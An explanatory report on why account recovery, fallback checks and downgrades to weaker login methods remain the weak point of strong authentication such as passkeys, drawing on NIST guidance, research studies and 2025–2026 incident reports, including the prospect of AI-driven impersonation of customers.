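# Account recovery and fallback checks as the weak point when AI can impersonate people

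## What fallback checks and account recovery are, and why every service has them

Account recovery is the process by which a person who can no longer log in to an online account regains control of it and sets up new ways to log in. A fallback is another check that a service offers on the spot when its normal identity check, the primary check, fails or is unavailable. Banks, email providers, employers and government agencies run both, through emailed reset links, codes sent to a phone, security questions, help desks and chat. Both exist for the account's rightful holder, the genuine user, but an impostor, meaning anyone else who claims to be that person, can try them too. AI software that can copy a face or voice, or talk to a support desk, could help an impostor because many of these routes depend on a person or program recognising the customer.

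### One customer, from enrolment to a lost phone

Ruth, an invented customer, opens a bank account on her phone. The app requires her to photograph her driving licence and film her face. The bank's software checks the licence for signs of forgery, her details against official records, and her face against the licence photograph. Once she passes, her phone creates a passkey, a login key stored on the device, and the bank links it to her account.

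From then on she logs in by looking at the phone. For large transfers, the bank also asks for a selfie to compare with the pictures from enrolment. One evening, in a dark kitchen, the comparison fails twice. The app offers to text her a code instead. She types it in, and the transfer goes through.

Some months later she leaves the phone on a train. She loses the passkey and the phone number that received the codes. She calls the bank from her sister's phone. A support agent asks for her date of birth, her address and the amount of a recent payment, then emails her a link. She opens it on a new phone, creates a new passkey, and has her account back.

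Opening the account involved identity proofing, which establishes who the applicant really is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the online identity rules for federal agencies, and private companies may adopt them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide proofing into three steps: identify the one person the applicant claims to be, confirm that the documents are genuine and accurate, and confirm that they belong to the applicant. The service then opens the account and attaches a way to log in, which is called enrolment.

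Ruth's daily login was authentication. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, volume SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), defines this as proof that a person possesses and controls an authenticator attached to the account, such as a password, phone, security key or passkey. A successful login gives the bank reason to think that today's visitor is the same one who came last week, but no new evidence of her real-world identity. A thief who has Ruth's phone and knows its PIN can log in as easily as she can.

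The texted code was a fallback because the bank had first asked for something else. It still counts as authentication, since it proves control of a phone number.

The phone call was account recovery. By then Ruth controlled nothing that the bank could test, so the bank had to decide on other grounds whether to give her new credentials. This is a bigger decision than the one about the code, because a fallback check lets a person in once without changing the account's credentials. Recovery replaces them, so an impostor who gets through it can end up with the only ones that work.

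People use "account recovery" more broadly than NIST does. Under NIST's standard, a customer who forgets a password but can still log in another way is simply adding a new authenticator. Recovery is for people who have lost control of what they need to log in. NIST recognises four general classes of recovery, including codes saved in advance and repeated identity proofing. Ruth's conversation with a support agent fits none of them, and a service may use such a method only on the basis of a documented risk analysis.

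### What counts as proof, and how a passkey works

Authenticators are based on something a person knows (a password), has (a phone or security key) or is (a face or fingerprint). Two-factor authentication, also called multi-factor authentication, requires two different kinds. A password plus a texted code qualifies, but a password plus the name of a first school does not, because both are things a person knows.

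It is still vulnerable to phishing. Ruth could type both into a fake website, and the criminals behind it could pass them on to the real bank while the code is valid. According to *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026), a statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), every traditional two-factor method can be phished this way, including app codes and prompts that ask the user to tap "approve".

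With a passkey, Ruth has nothing to type. *Passkeys*, an explainer by James L from the same agency, describes two stages. At registration, the phone generates a pair of related keys. It keeps the passkey secret and sends the other key, the verifier, to the bank. At login, the bank sends a challenge, a piece of data made for that one attempt. The phone reads the site's address from the browser or app, looks for a passkey made for that address, and asks Ruth to unlock it with her face, fingerprint or PIN. It then returns the challenge with proof that it holds the passkey, without sending the passkey itself, and the bank checks the proof with the verifier. On a look-alike site the address is wrong, so the phone has no passkey to offer, even if Ruth notices nothing odd.

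Passkeys are now common. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the industry body behind the standard, reports 5 billion in active use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. In January 2025, Whitehouse, David C and James L (2025) wrote in the NCSC's *Passkeys* that the technology was not ready for mass adoption across all services. In 2026 the agency began recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them.

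In the story, Ruth uses her face for two separate checks. When she logs in, her phone compares her face with a record stored on the phone and unlocks the passkey, and the bank never receives a picture. Even a flawless fake video of her won't help someone log in this way without her phone. For large transfers, she sends a selfie to the bank, whose own software does the comparison, so a good enough fake might succeed from anywhere. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing on the user's own device because a central system could let attackers work on a larger scale.

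### How a face match reaches a decision

No two pictures of a face are the same, because lighting, age and camera angle vary. Matching software therefore computes a similarity score instead of looking for an exact match. A NIST briefing on face recognition errors explains that this score should be high for two pictures of the same person. The system accepts the match if the score is at or above a threshold set by the operator, and otherwise rejects it.

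A matching algorithm can make two kinds of error. A false match accepts the wrong person, and a false non-match rejects the right one. For any given algorithm, raising the threshold lets fewer strangers through but rejects more real customers, such as those in poor light. Lowering it does the reverse. Only a better algorithm or a better picture reduces both errors.

For login, Temoshok and colleagues set a maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. For face matches during identity proofing, NIST allows the same false match rate but lowers the limit on false non-matches to 1 in 100. If a bank runs 100,000 selfie checks on genuine customers in a day at a 5% false non-match rate, 5,000 of them fail. Many will pass on a second try in better light, but the rest need another way to complete their business.

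NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web version of its login rules, explains that operators usually choose a threshold with a low false match rate because a rejected customer can try again or use another method. So a face match can be strict partly because a fallback exists. A bank that sets its face check to let in fewer strangers also sends more genuine customers to the texted code. Under the NIST rules, after 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if the system also screens for fakes, the system must switch the biometric off and offer another factor if the user already has one.

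Commercial systems vary a good deal in how well they match a smartphone selfie to the photograph on an identity document. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 vendors' products with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the basic thresholds and five met the department's stricter goals. Some products had trouble cropping the portrait out of the document, a step that comes before the faces are compared.

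### Fakes held up to the camera, and fakes that bypass it

The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to what the standard calls a zero-effort impostor, a stranger who presents his own face. It doesn't measure protection against someone who tries to pass as the account holder. Temoshok and colleagues give this as one reason for allowing only limited use of biometrics. Another is that a face is not a secret, since anyone can photograph it and a good picture is often already online.

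A presentation attack shows a fake face to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a second screen, or plays a fake voice to a real microphone. The usual defence is liveness detection, software that tries to tell a live person from a recording or a synthetic image. Temoshok and colleagues require a defence against presentation attacks wherever a login uses face recognition, and recommend that fewer than 7 in 100 such attacks succeed in testing. That ceiling is about 700 times the 1 in 10,000 limit on false matches, which gives a sense of how much less reliable a face match is against a prepared attacker, though good products will do better. Temoshok and colleagues forbid voice matching for login.

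In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fake video or audio into the software in place of the signal from the camera or microphone, so the bank's software receives what looks like a normal recording. In its volume on identity proofing, NIST describes attackers who combine this technique with generative AI, and judges that every type of remote proofing is in some way vulnerable to it, including a video call with a trained employee. Liveness detection helps, since the forged video must also pass as a live person, but NIST does not consider it sufficient. Its rules therefore require services to look for evidence that a real sensor produced the footage, for example by detecting a virtual camera, and to examine the footage for signs of forgery.

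### Why a service cannot close the other doors

A bank that accepted only a passkey, or any service with no way to recover an account, would lose genuine users every day. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for identity professionals, points out that users forget passwords and lose, wipe, break or sell the phones that hold their keys. They also lose access to the email addresses their accounts depend on.

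Other people cannot use a given method in the first place. Passkeys rely on private access to a device, as Whitehouse and colleagues note, which households that share one tablet and people who go online at a library don't have. Sensors also read some people's fingerprints or faces badly. For identity proofing, NIST expects that older people, people with disabilities, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by natural disasters, among others, may need a trained referee who can make a judgement when the standard process doesn't work for them.

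Under SP 800-63B-4, a service must always give users a non-biometric alternative and may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator. A service that follows the standard therefore cannot make a face match the only way to log in.

Some services do accept permanent lockout in exchange for simplicity. Saxe says, for example, that a Reddit user who loses their password, second-factor devices and saved backup codes cannot recover the account. That may be tolerable for a discussion site, but a bank that holds someone's wages could hardly adopt the same policy.

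Better preparation reduces the need for recovery. NIST advises services to encourage every user to keep at least two separate ways to log in, so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out. Many passkeys also synchronise through a cloud account, and Ruth could have restored hers to the new phone if she had set this up. The cloud provider would then have to decide whether the person asking for access to that account is Ruth. Saxe warns that the companies that store passkeys handle this differently, and that the security of each has to be judged separately.

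Saxe's own family had an account with a badly flawed recovery process. They held shares through an online portal, and every year he needed to collect the tax forms but could not remember the password. To recover access, he gave his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth, then downloaded the documents. The portal did not make him reset the password or tell the account holder that someone had logged in. Recovery had become his usual way to log in, and anyone who knew those two facts could have done the same. Saxe's rule is that recovery must be at least as secure as the login it replaces. His bank comes closer to meeting it, because he can regain access by visiting a branch with government identification. Fraud is possible there too, but it is hard to commit on a large scale in person.

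Ruth's bank had a strong login, with a telephone line as a fallback. Whitehouse and colleagues expect attackers to make more recovery and reset requests by email, phone or chat as passkeys make other attacks harder. An attacker could not have talked the passkey out of Ruth's phone, but the support agent had only a voice, three personal facts and an email address to go on. If AI can pass as a person on the channels a service trusts, the recovery route may decide who gets in, however strong the login is.

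## How several ways into one account combine

To use Ruth's passkey, an impostor needs her phone and a way to unlock it, but he needs neither if the bank's support line lets him set up a new passkey. His task is harder when the bank requires several proofs together, but each alternative it accepts in their place makes it easier.

### The arithmetic of "all of these" and "any of these"

Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance of learning a customer's password and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the phone that receives her codes. If the bank requires both, and getting one doesn't make him more likely to get the other, his chance of getting in is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Each further proof the bank requires reduces his chance in the same way.

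For alternative routes, it is easiest to start with the chance that he fails at every one. If p is his chance of success on a route, he fails there with chance 1 − p. Multiplying these figures together gives the chance that he fails everywhere, and whatever remains is his chance of getting in:

chance of entry = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, with invented values, that an impostor can get into a bank account through the login with probability 0.0001, the emailed reset link with probability 0.01 and the help desk with probability 0.05. He fails at all three with probability 0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9404, so he gets in 5.96% of the time. If the bank cuts his chance at the login by a factor of 100, he still gets in 5.95% of the time. If it instead halves his chance at the help desk to 0.025, he gets in 3.48% of the time.

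The formula assumes that the routes are independent, so failure on one does not change the chance of failure on another. In *Flexibility Has a Price*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system with real biometric data. It accepted a face, an iris, a hand or any combination of these, and they set each of the seven options to admit about 1% of strangers. In 6,804 login attempts by the wrong person, the face, iris and hand checks admitted 1.03%, 1.09% and 1.21%. At least one of the three admitted 3.31%, close to the 3.29% the formula predicts.

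With all seven options open, the formula predicts about 7.2%, but the measured figure was 4.42%. The combined options reuse the same face, iris and hand, so they mostly admit strangers whom a single check has already let through. The formula fits the three single checks closely partly because Wang and colleagues paired the hands and irises with faces from a different collection, so passing the face check could hardly affect a stranger's chance of passing the other two. In a second test, with the faces and voices of 43 people, opening every option raised the risk only from 1.68% to 2.52%, a difference that rests on eleven attempts and could be chance. All these impostors were ordinary strangers, and none used a fake.

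However much the routes overlap, the combined risk is at least that of the weakest route and at most the sum of all the routes' risks. For the invented bank, that is between 5% and 6.01%. Independence therefore matters little when one route is much weaker than the rest, but it matters a great deal when a service requires several proofs together. If a single theft yields both the password and the phone, the thief's chance rises back from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

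Wang and colleagues conclude that a service should set a risk target for all the routes into an account together, then work out how strict each one must be. If three routes are independent and equally risky, a service must hold each to a risk of about 0.33% to keep the total at 1%.

The formula counts only impostors, but an account also fails when its owner can't get in. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) counts both as failures. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of losing each of two credentials, and nobody can steal either. If one credential is enough to log in, adding the second raises the chance that she, and only she, can get in from 90% to 99%. Now suppose the first credential is unchanged, but the second can't be lost and has a 10% chance of leaking. Accepting either leaves her at 90%, because the second credential removes a 10% chance of lockout but adds a 10%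 chance of a break-in. An extra route is worth having if it protects against loss without being easy to steal, and personal facts fall far short of that.

### A stricter check and a longer queue

The formula assumes that an impostor chooses to try each route, but in practice a service often sends him to the next one. A hypothetical telephone bank receives calls from 1,000,000 genuine customers and 1,000 impostors. An automatic check wrongly rejects 5% of the customers and correctly rejects 95% of the impostors. Everyone it rejects goes to staff, who let through 20% of the impostors they deal with.

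The check admits 50 impostors directly. Staff see the other 950 and admit 190 of them, so 240 get in in total. Staff also see 50,000 genuine customers, about 53 for every impostor they see.

The bank then buys a check that stops 99% of impostors but also rejects 10% of genuine customers. It could instead keep its existing check and train staff until they let through 10% of impostors rather than 20%.

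| | Enter directly | Enter through staff | Total | Genuine customers sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 50 | 190 | 240 | 50,000 |
| Stricter check | 10 | 198 | 208 | 100,000 |
| Better staff | 50 | 95 | 145 | 50,000 |

The stricter check admits a fifth as many impostors as the old one, but the total number who get in falls by only 13%, and the queue for staff doubles. Even with a perfect check, 200 would get in, because all 1,000 impostors would go to staff, who pass one in five. The longer queue may also change how staff behave. If the extra work made them pass a little over 23% of impostors instead of 20%, more impostors would get in than before the bank bought the new check.

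Staff have a reason to be lenient, too. Suppose that in the original system they turn away 5% of the genuine customers they meet. They then refuse 2,500 customers and stop 760 impostors, so more than three in four refusals are mistakes. The refused customers complain, and employees learn from experience that a suspicious caller is usually a genuine customer.

In the cases so far, the impostor has tried to pass the check and failed. He could also fail it on purpose, or claim that he can't use it, to reach the staff. This is a form of downgrade attack, which makes a system use a weaker method than the strongest one both sides support.

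### Maps of which account opens which

The three routes in the first example all belonged to the bank, but one ran through Ruth's email account, which has its own routes. *User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to map such connections. Each account, device, password or other credential is a point, with arrows to whatever it helps to open. The arrows' colours show whether a person needs several things together or can choose among them.

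Here is a small graph for Ruth, supposing that her email provider resets a forgotten password by text message and that her phone displays incoming texts while locked:

- locked phone + PIN → unlocked phone → bank
- email password → email account
- locked phone → text messages → email account
- email account + three personal facts → bank

The person who picks up her phone on the train doesn't know the PIN, so he can't use the first line, but the third and fourth lines don't require it. He can read the texts, take over the email account, perhaps find her address and latest payment in the inbox, and then ask the bank for a link. Someone who examined only the bank's passkey and help desk, or only the email account's password and reset code, would miss this path from a locked phone to the bank.

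Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, call an account's recovery route a backdoor if a particular kind of attacker can get in through it but not through the normal login. The definition depends on the attacker because a route that helps a phone thief may be useless to someone who buys stolen passwords. In early 2020 they drew graphs of how 20 people's accounts and devices were connected, based on what the participants told them. Each graph had between 30 and 59 points. For 14 of the 20 people, the point that gave the most access was a device, and in eight of those cases it was the phone. Many graphs had backdoors for an attacker who can intercept texts, and some had them for a thief with the phone. Security questions did not produce a backdoor in any of the graphs, often because the service also required other recovery steps, which limits the harm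 a weak check can do.

Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, applied the method to 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, whom they surveyed in January 2023. They rated each proof low, medium or high. If an account required several proofs together, they used the rating of the strongest, and if any one was enough, they used the rating of the weakest. No Google account rated high and most rated low, even though 68% of the Google users had switched on a second factor. The main reason was that 80% had a recovery email address. Büttner and Gruschka rated every such address low because they could not check how well its owner protected it, so the result is a worst case. Their model also leaves out the extra checks that Google makes when a login looks unusual. Still, under their rules, only an account with a security key and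 every recovery method turned off could have rated high, and few people would dare to use that setup.

Their survey also found that supposedly separate proofs of identity can fail together. For ten Google users and sixteen Apple users, losing one phone could mean losing the account. The same phone often received both the login code and the recovery code, so a thief who could unlock it might need nothing else.

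A graph drawn on one day doesn't show what an intruder does next, so *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cover changes over time, as owners and attackers add or remove credentials. For example, after an impostor replaces Ruth's passkey with his own, she is the one who must call the help desk.

### Price, repeated attempts and warnings

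Attackers have limited budgets, so they rarely try every route on every account. They care about the cost of each stolen account, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a call to the help desk costs $10 in time and works 5% of the time, each stolen account costs $200. If an attempt on the emailed reset costs 10 cents and works 1% of the time, each stolen account costs $10. An attacker who wants thousands of ordinary accounts will choose the reset, even though a help desk call is five times as likely to work, and will save calls for wealthy customers.

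AI could change the result without improving anyone's chance of deceiving a help-desk agent. If software that talks like a person could make the same call for 50 cents, taking an account through the help desk would also cost $10. The 0.05 in the formula would stay the same, but it would be worth calling about far more people.

An impostor who can make attempts easily is also likely to make more of them. With a 5% chance per call, and a different agent each time who knows nothing of the earlier calls, five calls give a 22.6% chance of at least one success. A limit on attempts helps only if it covers all the routes together, since otherwise an impostor who runs out of tries on the website can start again by phone. In Wang and colleagues' system, one limit covers all seven options, and an attempt counts as soon as it begins, even if the user breaks it off. In their results, an impostor who presented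 the same samples each time and switched to another option after every rejection got in 1.03% of the time with one attempt, 3.31% with three and 4.42% with seven. The drawback of a limit is that anyone who wants to annoy Ruth can use up her attempts.

Waiting periods and alerts can lower the same figures. Suppose the bank holds every help-desk reset for two days and warns the customer, and four customers in five see the warning and object. The chance of a successful impersonation through that route falls from 5% to 1%, and the total for the bank falls from 5.96% to 2%, a larger reduction than halving the help desk's error rate would give. But the warning has to reach the customer somewhere the impostor doesn't control, so an alert to an email account he has already taken over doesn't help.

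A login can't use this defence, since nobody will wait two days to see a balance. People rarely recover accounts, so recovery is the one place a service can ask them to wait. Mouallem and Eyal prove that if messages may take any length of time to arrive, no exchange of questions and warnings can do better than a fixed rule about which credentials are enough. A delay adds security only when the service can reasonably expect the owner to answer before the wait ends.

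### Do attackers move when the login gets stronger?

If attackers take the easiest way into an account, a better login should drive them towards recovery. The NCSC and others in the field expect this. In *Lost and Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao (2025) pointed out that logins have advanced from passwords to passkeys while recovery still relies on texts and emails, so attackers can bypass the stronger login. In *What Okta and Microsoft's Approaches Tell Us About the Future of Identity Security*, Painter (2026) argues that attackers target enrolment and recovery as login improves. The article is an opinion piece, and Painter runs Nametag, which sells identity verification.

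There is good evidence that account recovery is often weak. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on web logins, describes a study in which researchers posed as users who had lost their second factor and regained accounts on 10 of 71 websites by supplying only facts about the account. This shows that criminals have an opportunity, but not that more of them have begun to use it.

Reports from 2026 show criminals adapting to passkeys, mostly by exploiting enrolment. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit called iAuthFlow V2 that can register a passkey belonging to the attacker, who then keeps access after the victim changes the password. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes criminals who send bogus invitations to set up a passkey and use the victim's cooperation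 to add their own login method. As the argument predicts, these attackers exploit the step where a new passkey is added rather than the passkey's cryptography. The reports cover individual cases, however, and don't show how common the practice is.

The best-known figure on the other side comes from Google, which had automatically turned on two-step verification for 150 million accounts by the end of 2021. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) gives the reported result as a 50% fall in account theft. That figure already includes thefts by anyone who switched to recovery, so at least in this case most thieves did not simply find another way in. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that an account with only a password often has a login weaker than its recovery routes, and strengthening the weakest route helps a lot. A service that already uses passkeys cannot expect the same easy gain.

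Recovery's share of account thefts can rise even when attackers haven't moved to it. For example, a service might lose 50 accounts a month through the login and 10 through recovery. If it introduces passkeys and losses through the login fall to one, recovery's share of thefts rises from 17% to 91%, although attackers haven't changed their methods and the service is much safer. To find out whether attackers have moved to recovery, the service has to compare the number of recovery thefts per account before and after the change.

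## How attackers force a switch to a weaker method

An impostor who cannot beat a strong login can try to get the service or the customer to switch to a weaker method. Engineers dealt with this kind of attack in web encryption long before passkeys existed. Their fix works well between two computers, but only part of it applies when one side is a person.

### Downgrades in web encryption

TLS, originally called SSL, is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Browsers and sites differ in the versions and algorithms they support, so every connection starts with a negotiation called a handshake. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports, and the site picks one. The two sides then exchange values that they use to calculate the same secret keys, and the site signs some of its messages to prove its identity.

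Someone who controls the network, such as the operator of a rogue wireless hotspot, can alter those messages on the way. According to *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018), an analysis of fifteen such attacks, an attacker could edit the browser's list in SSL 2.0 until only the weakest method remained. SSL 3.0 therefore ended the handshake with a check. Each side sends a code calculated from the secret keys and every handshake message it has sent or received. If anyone has changed a message, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

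The keys that protect this check come out of the same negotiation, however, and in 2015 researchers published an attack called Logjam that exploited the fact. Many sites still supported "export-grade" encryption, a relic of old US export restrictions, with keys of at most 512 bits. The attack had four steps:

1. The browser asks for strong encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export grade.
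2. The site agrees to export grade, and the attacker changes the answer back, so the browser receives the name of a method it asked for.
3. The site sends weak key values with a signature. The signature covers the values but not the name of the method, so the browser accepts them.
4. The attacker works out the secret keys from the weak values while the handshake is still running, then forges the closing codes in both directions.

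The codes match, and the attacker can read everything. The attack worked even if the browser didn't support export-grade encryption, as long as the site did. FREAK, from the same year, applied the idea to a different kind of key exchange and relied on a bug that made some browsers accept a weak key they had not requested.

The POODLE attack, from 2014, could force some browsers to use a weaker version of the encryption protocol without altering any messages. When a connection failed for any reason, these browsers retried with an older version in case the site didn't support the newer one. An attacker only had to block the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which had a flaw that let the attacker decrypt parts of the traffic, including the cookies that keep a user logged in. Because the browser itself had requested the weak version, the two sides' records of the negotiation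 matched.

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, now has the site sign the entire handshake with its long-term key, so an attacker who breaks the keys of one connection still cannot forge the record of the handshake. To expose a fallback that an attacker has forced, a site that supports version 1.3 but settles on version 1.2 puts a marker in its reply, and a browser that also supports 1.3 ends the connection when it finds the marker. The standard also removes weak options by dropping the older encryption algorithms and forbidding versions 1.0 and 1.1.

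Removing old methods prevents weak encryption even when nobody has tampered with the negotiation. A signed record can't do this because it only reveals tampering by a third party. If a browser supports only an old method, the record is correct, and the site must either accept weak encryption or refuse the connection.

### Fifty-one people with a security key

Security keys are small devices that resist phishing in the same way as passkeys. In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most visited websites in the Alexa ranking and found that 23, run by ten organisations, supported security keys. All 23 let users choose a weaker method at login, and most made them register the weaker method before they could add a key.

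Ulqinaku and colleagues then built a fake Google login page that asked for the password, then the security key, then a six-digit code from an app. A real attacker would enter the password on the real site, choose the code option there, and enter the code, discarding the key's response because he can't use it. The victim sees three steps instead of the usual two. The fake page copied the sentence "This extra step shows that it's really you trying to sign in" from Google's own code page.

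The researchers recruited 26 people in Ottawa and 25 in Zürich in late 2019, with an advertisement for a study of email programs. Each participant played Jordan Hart, a new employee at a technology company, and received a laptop, a phone, a security key and a sheet that warned about phishing. A researcher playing the IT manager had them log in with the key and showed them the code app as a backup in case of technical difficulties. The participants then worked through 15 emails over five pretend days, and four of the emails led to the fake page.

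Of the 51 participants, 45 entered Jordan's login details there. People may be careless with an invented account, so Ulqinaku and colleagues did not count all 45 as victims. In interviews afterwards, they asked participants to suppose that half of them had visited fake websites and to say whether they thought they were in that half. They classed as susceptible the 28 people (55%) who had entered the details and could not name a phishing email or genuine warning sign. Another 18 (35%) were potentially susceptible. Of these, 17 had entered the details but could name a sign, and one had neither entered the details nor noticed anything. The other five (10%) noticed something wrong and did not enter the details.

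Those five spotted ordinary clues, such as an odd web address or clumsy wording. Ulqinaku and colleagues found no participant who escaped the phishing only because of the key. Three participants said the key made them feel safe, and some thought the request for a code was extra protection.

The 55% is a poor estimate of what would happen in a real company. The participants were mostly young, many had never used such a key, and the researchers had moved some of the phishing emails out of the spam folder by hand. The study also had no comparison group without keys, so it cannot show how much protection a key gives on average. There is better evidence that people asked for a weaker method on top of a strong one seldom treat the request as a warning.

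The fake page used an older browser interface that let a site request the key without any message from the browser. The newer interface always opens a window naming the site, which an attentive user might notice. But an attacker can avoid that window by never asking for the key and claiming that the key service is down. Ulqinaku and colleagues described this variant but did not test it.

*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) concludes that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords and older two-factor methods rather than replacing them. An automated search of the 100,000 most popular websites detected passkey support on 9,397, about 12% of those it could reach. Much of that support came through buttons such as "Sign in with Google" rather than the site's own system. The search examined only public login pages and never logged in, so it could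 not count the sites that let customers turn off the weaker methods.

### What attackers have tried since

*Don't Phish-let Me Down*, published in 2025 by the security company Proofpoint, demonstrates a downgrade attack on Microsoft's login system for organisations, which does not support passkeys in every browser. The attacker's server sits between the victim and Microsoft and reports a browser that lacks support. Microsoft itself then shows an error and asks the victim to choose another method. When the victim does, the attacker captures the password and the session cookie. The attack works only if the account has a second method, but Proofpoint notes that it usually does, because administrators keep one for recovery. As with the edited list in SSL 2.0, a relay misreports what one side supports, and nothing later in the login reveals the false report.

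Proofpoint had not seen criminals use this technique when it published. It suggested that accounts with weaker protection were easier targets, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use it.

Attackers were already using cruder versions. In *Threat actors*, Winterford (2025) describes a campaign in which criminals posed as a company's chief executive on the messaging service Slack and asked staff to sign in without Okta FastPass, a phishing-resistant login app. Winterford works for Okta, which sells the app. He also reports that attackers had earlier tried to talk employees with high-level access into unplugging their security keys, and later used pages that made people think the key was defective. He gives no figures for how many of these downgrade attempts succeeded.

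The best-known case of 2025 turned out not to be a downgrade. On 17 July the security company Expel published *PoisonSeed bypassing FIDO keys to 'fetch' user accounts* (Nahorney and Overstreet, 2025). According to the report, a phishing site stole an employee's password, started a login on the company's real page and asked for cross-device sign-in, which lets people log in on a computer with a passkey held on their phone. The phishing site then displayed the QR code from the real page, and the employee scanned it, which logged the attacker in.

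Critics pointed out that the standard requires the phone to be near the computer that is logging in, which it checks over Bluetooth. Biometric Update's *Hackers successfully use social engineering attacks against FIDO keys* reports the objection of Dan Goodin, an editor at Ars Technica, that the attack as described would have failed and that Expel had probably seen a downgrade to a weaker method. Expel changed its wording from "bypass" to "downgrade" on 18 July (SC Media, 2025), then withdrew that claim too a week later. Expel's *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025) explains that the logs recorded a correct password followed only by failed checks, and that the attacker never got access. With both claims retracted, the case no longer supports the argument that criminals can break or downgrade passkeys.

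Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, ranked known attacks on passkeys by difficulty. They rated most attacks on the passkey itself as medium or hard, because the attacker needs malware on the victim's device or has to be close by. The cross-device attack, for instance, can work for someone within Bluetooth range. They rated what they call passkey reduction as easy. In this attack, a fake page leaves out the passkey option, or reports an error when the victim picks it, and then asks for the password. The ratings reflect their judgement of the effort involved. They built and ran two of the harder attacks but not this one, so they have no success rate for it.

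Evidence of real attacks from 2026 points more towards abuse of passkey enrolment than towards downgrades. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a campaign that since April has used phone calls and fake passkey pages to target Microsoft 365 customers in industries including healthcare and aviation. Downgrades are harder to count. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* reports phishing sites that mention passkeys as a login option, but some had copied that text from the real page, so the mention alone isn't evidence of a downgrade attack.

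### Why a person cannot check the negotiation

Suppose Ruth, the bank customer from the earlier examples, lands on a fake page and reads that passkeys are temporarily unavailable. The bank sees only that someone typed her password and chose a texted code, as real customers do every day. When a browser and a site set up a TLS connection, they can detect this kind of tampering because both keep a full record of the exchange. The site signs its record with a key the attacker doesn't have, and the browser ends the connection if the records differ. Ruth has no signed record of which login methods the bank offered, so she can't check the page's claim. Her passkey could have exposed the fake page, but the attacker's message persuades her not to use it.

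The customer also has good reason to believe the message, because phones run out of battery and some browsers don't support the stronger method. A browser can treat every mismatch as an attack, but a customer who did the same would be unable to use her account whenever something broke.

A bank could tell a customer afterwards that somebody chose a code instead of her passkey, and ask whether it was her. The closest equivalent in TLS is the end of the handshake, when each side sends a code that lets the other detect whether an attacker tampered with the choice of method. The Logjam attack got past this check because the attacker could break the weakened key exchange and then forge the codes. The bank's message fails for the same reason if the weaker method has already given the attacker access to the customer's inbox, because the attacker can then answer or delete the message.

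The problem is worse on a phone call. An impostor calls the bank as Ruth and claims that her phone is broken, or that the face scan keeps rejecting her. He is like a browser that lists only old methods. Because he is one of the two parties and not someone between them, both sides' records of the call would match, so signing and comparing them cannot help. That leaves the other half of the TLS fix, which is to refuse the weak method.

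The claim also lets the attacker choose what he has to imitate. If he can copy Ruth's voice but not her face, he says the camera isn't working. If he can copy neither, he may ask for the check that relies on personal facts.

The bank has some evidence outside the attacker's control. Its records might show that Ruth's passkey worked an hour ago on the phone he says fell into a lake last week. It can also send a prompt to that phone. If Ruth objects, the bank knows he is an impostor, but a lack of response doesn't settle the matter because she could have lost the phone or be asleep.

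### Refusing the weaker method

A service can do the equivalent of deleting old encryption by refusing weak login methods from any customer who has registered a strong one. A fake error message then achieves little, because no code would let the attacker in. Winterford stresses that giving every employee a strong method is not enough unless the administrator also sets a policy requiring it. Berladskyy and Aßmuth similarly point out that when an account requires both a password and a passkey, a thief who tricks someone out of the password still lacks the passkey.

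People need a backup way to log in, so Ulqinaku and colleagues propose that services allow only backups that resist the same attacks as the main method, such as a passkey on a phone as backup for a security key. At the time, Google's Advanced Protection, an optional programme for people such as politicians and journalists, took a similar approach. It required at least two keys, and Google warned that anyone who lost them all might wait a few days to get back in.

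The rule has to cover every way into an account. Ulqinaku and colleagues point out that a service must also cut off older apps and email programs that cannot use the strong method, or the attacker will connect through one of those. The page for adding a new key matters as well. In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, Yadav and Seamons (2023) tested what ten popular services required from a logged-in user before registering another security key. Four required nothing, five required only the password, and the tenth, Twitter, allowed just one key per account. On services like the other nine, an attacker who gets in once through a weaker method might add his own key and then log in with the strong method. Yadav and Seamons recommend that services require the existing key before adding a new one.

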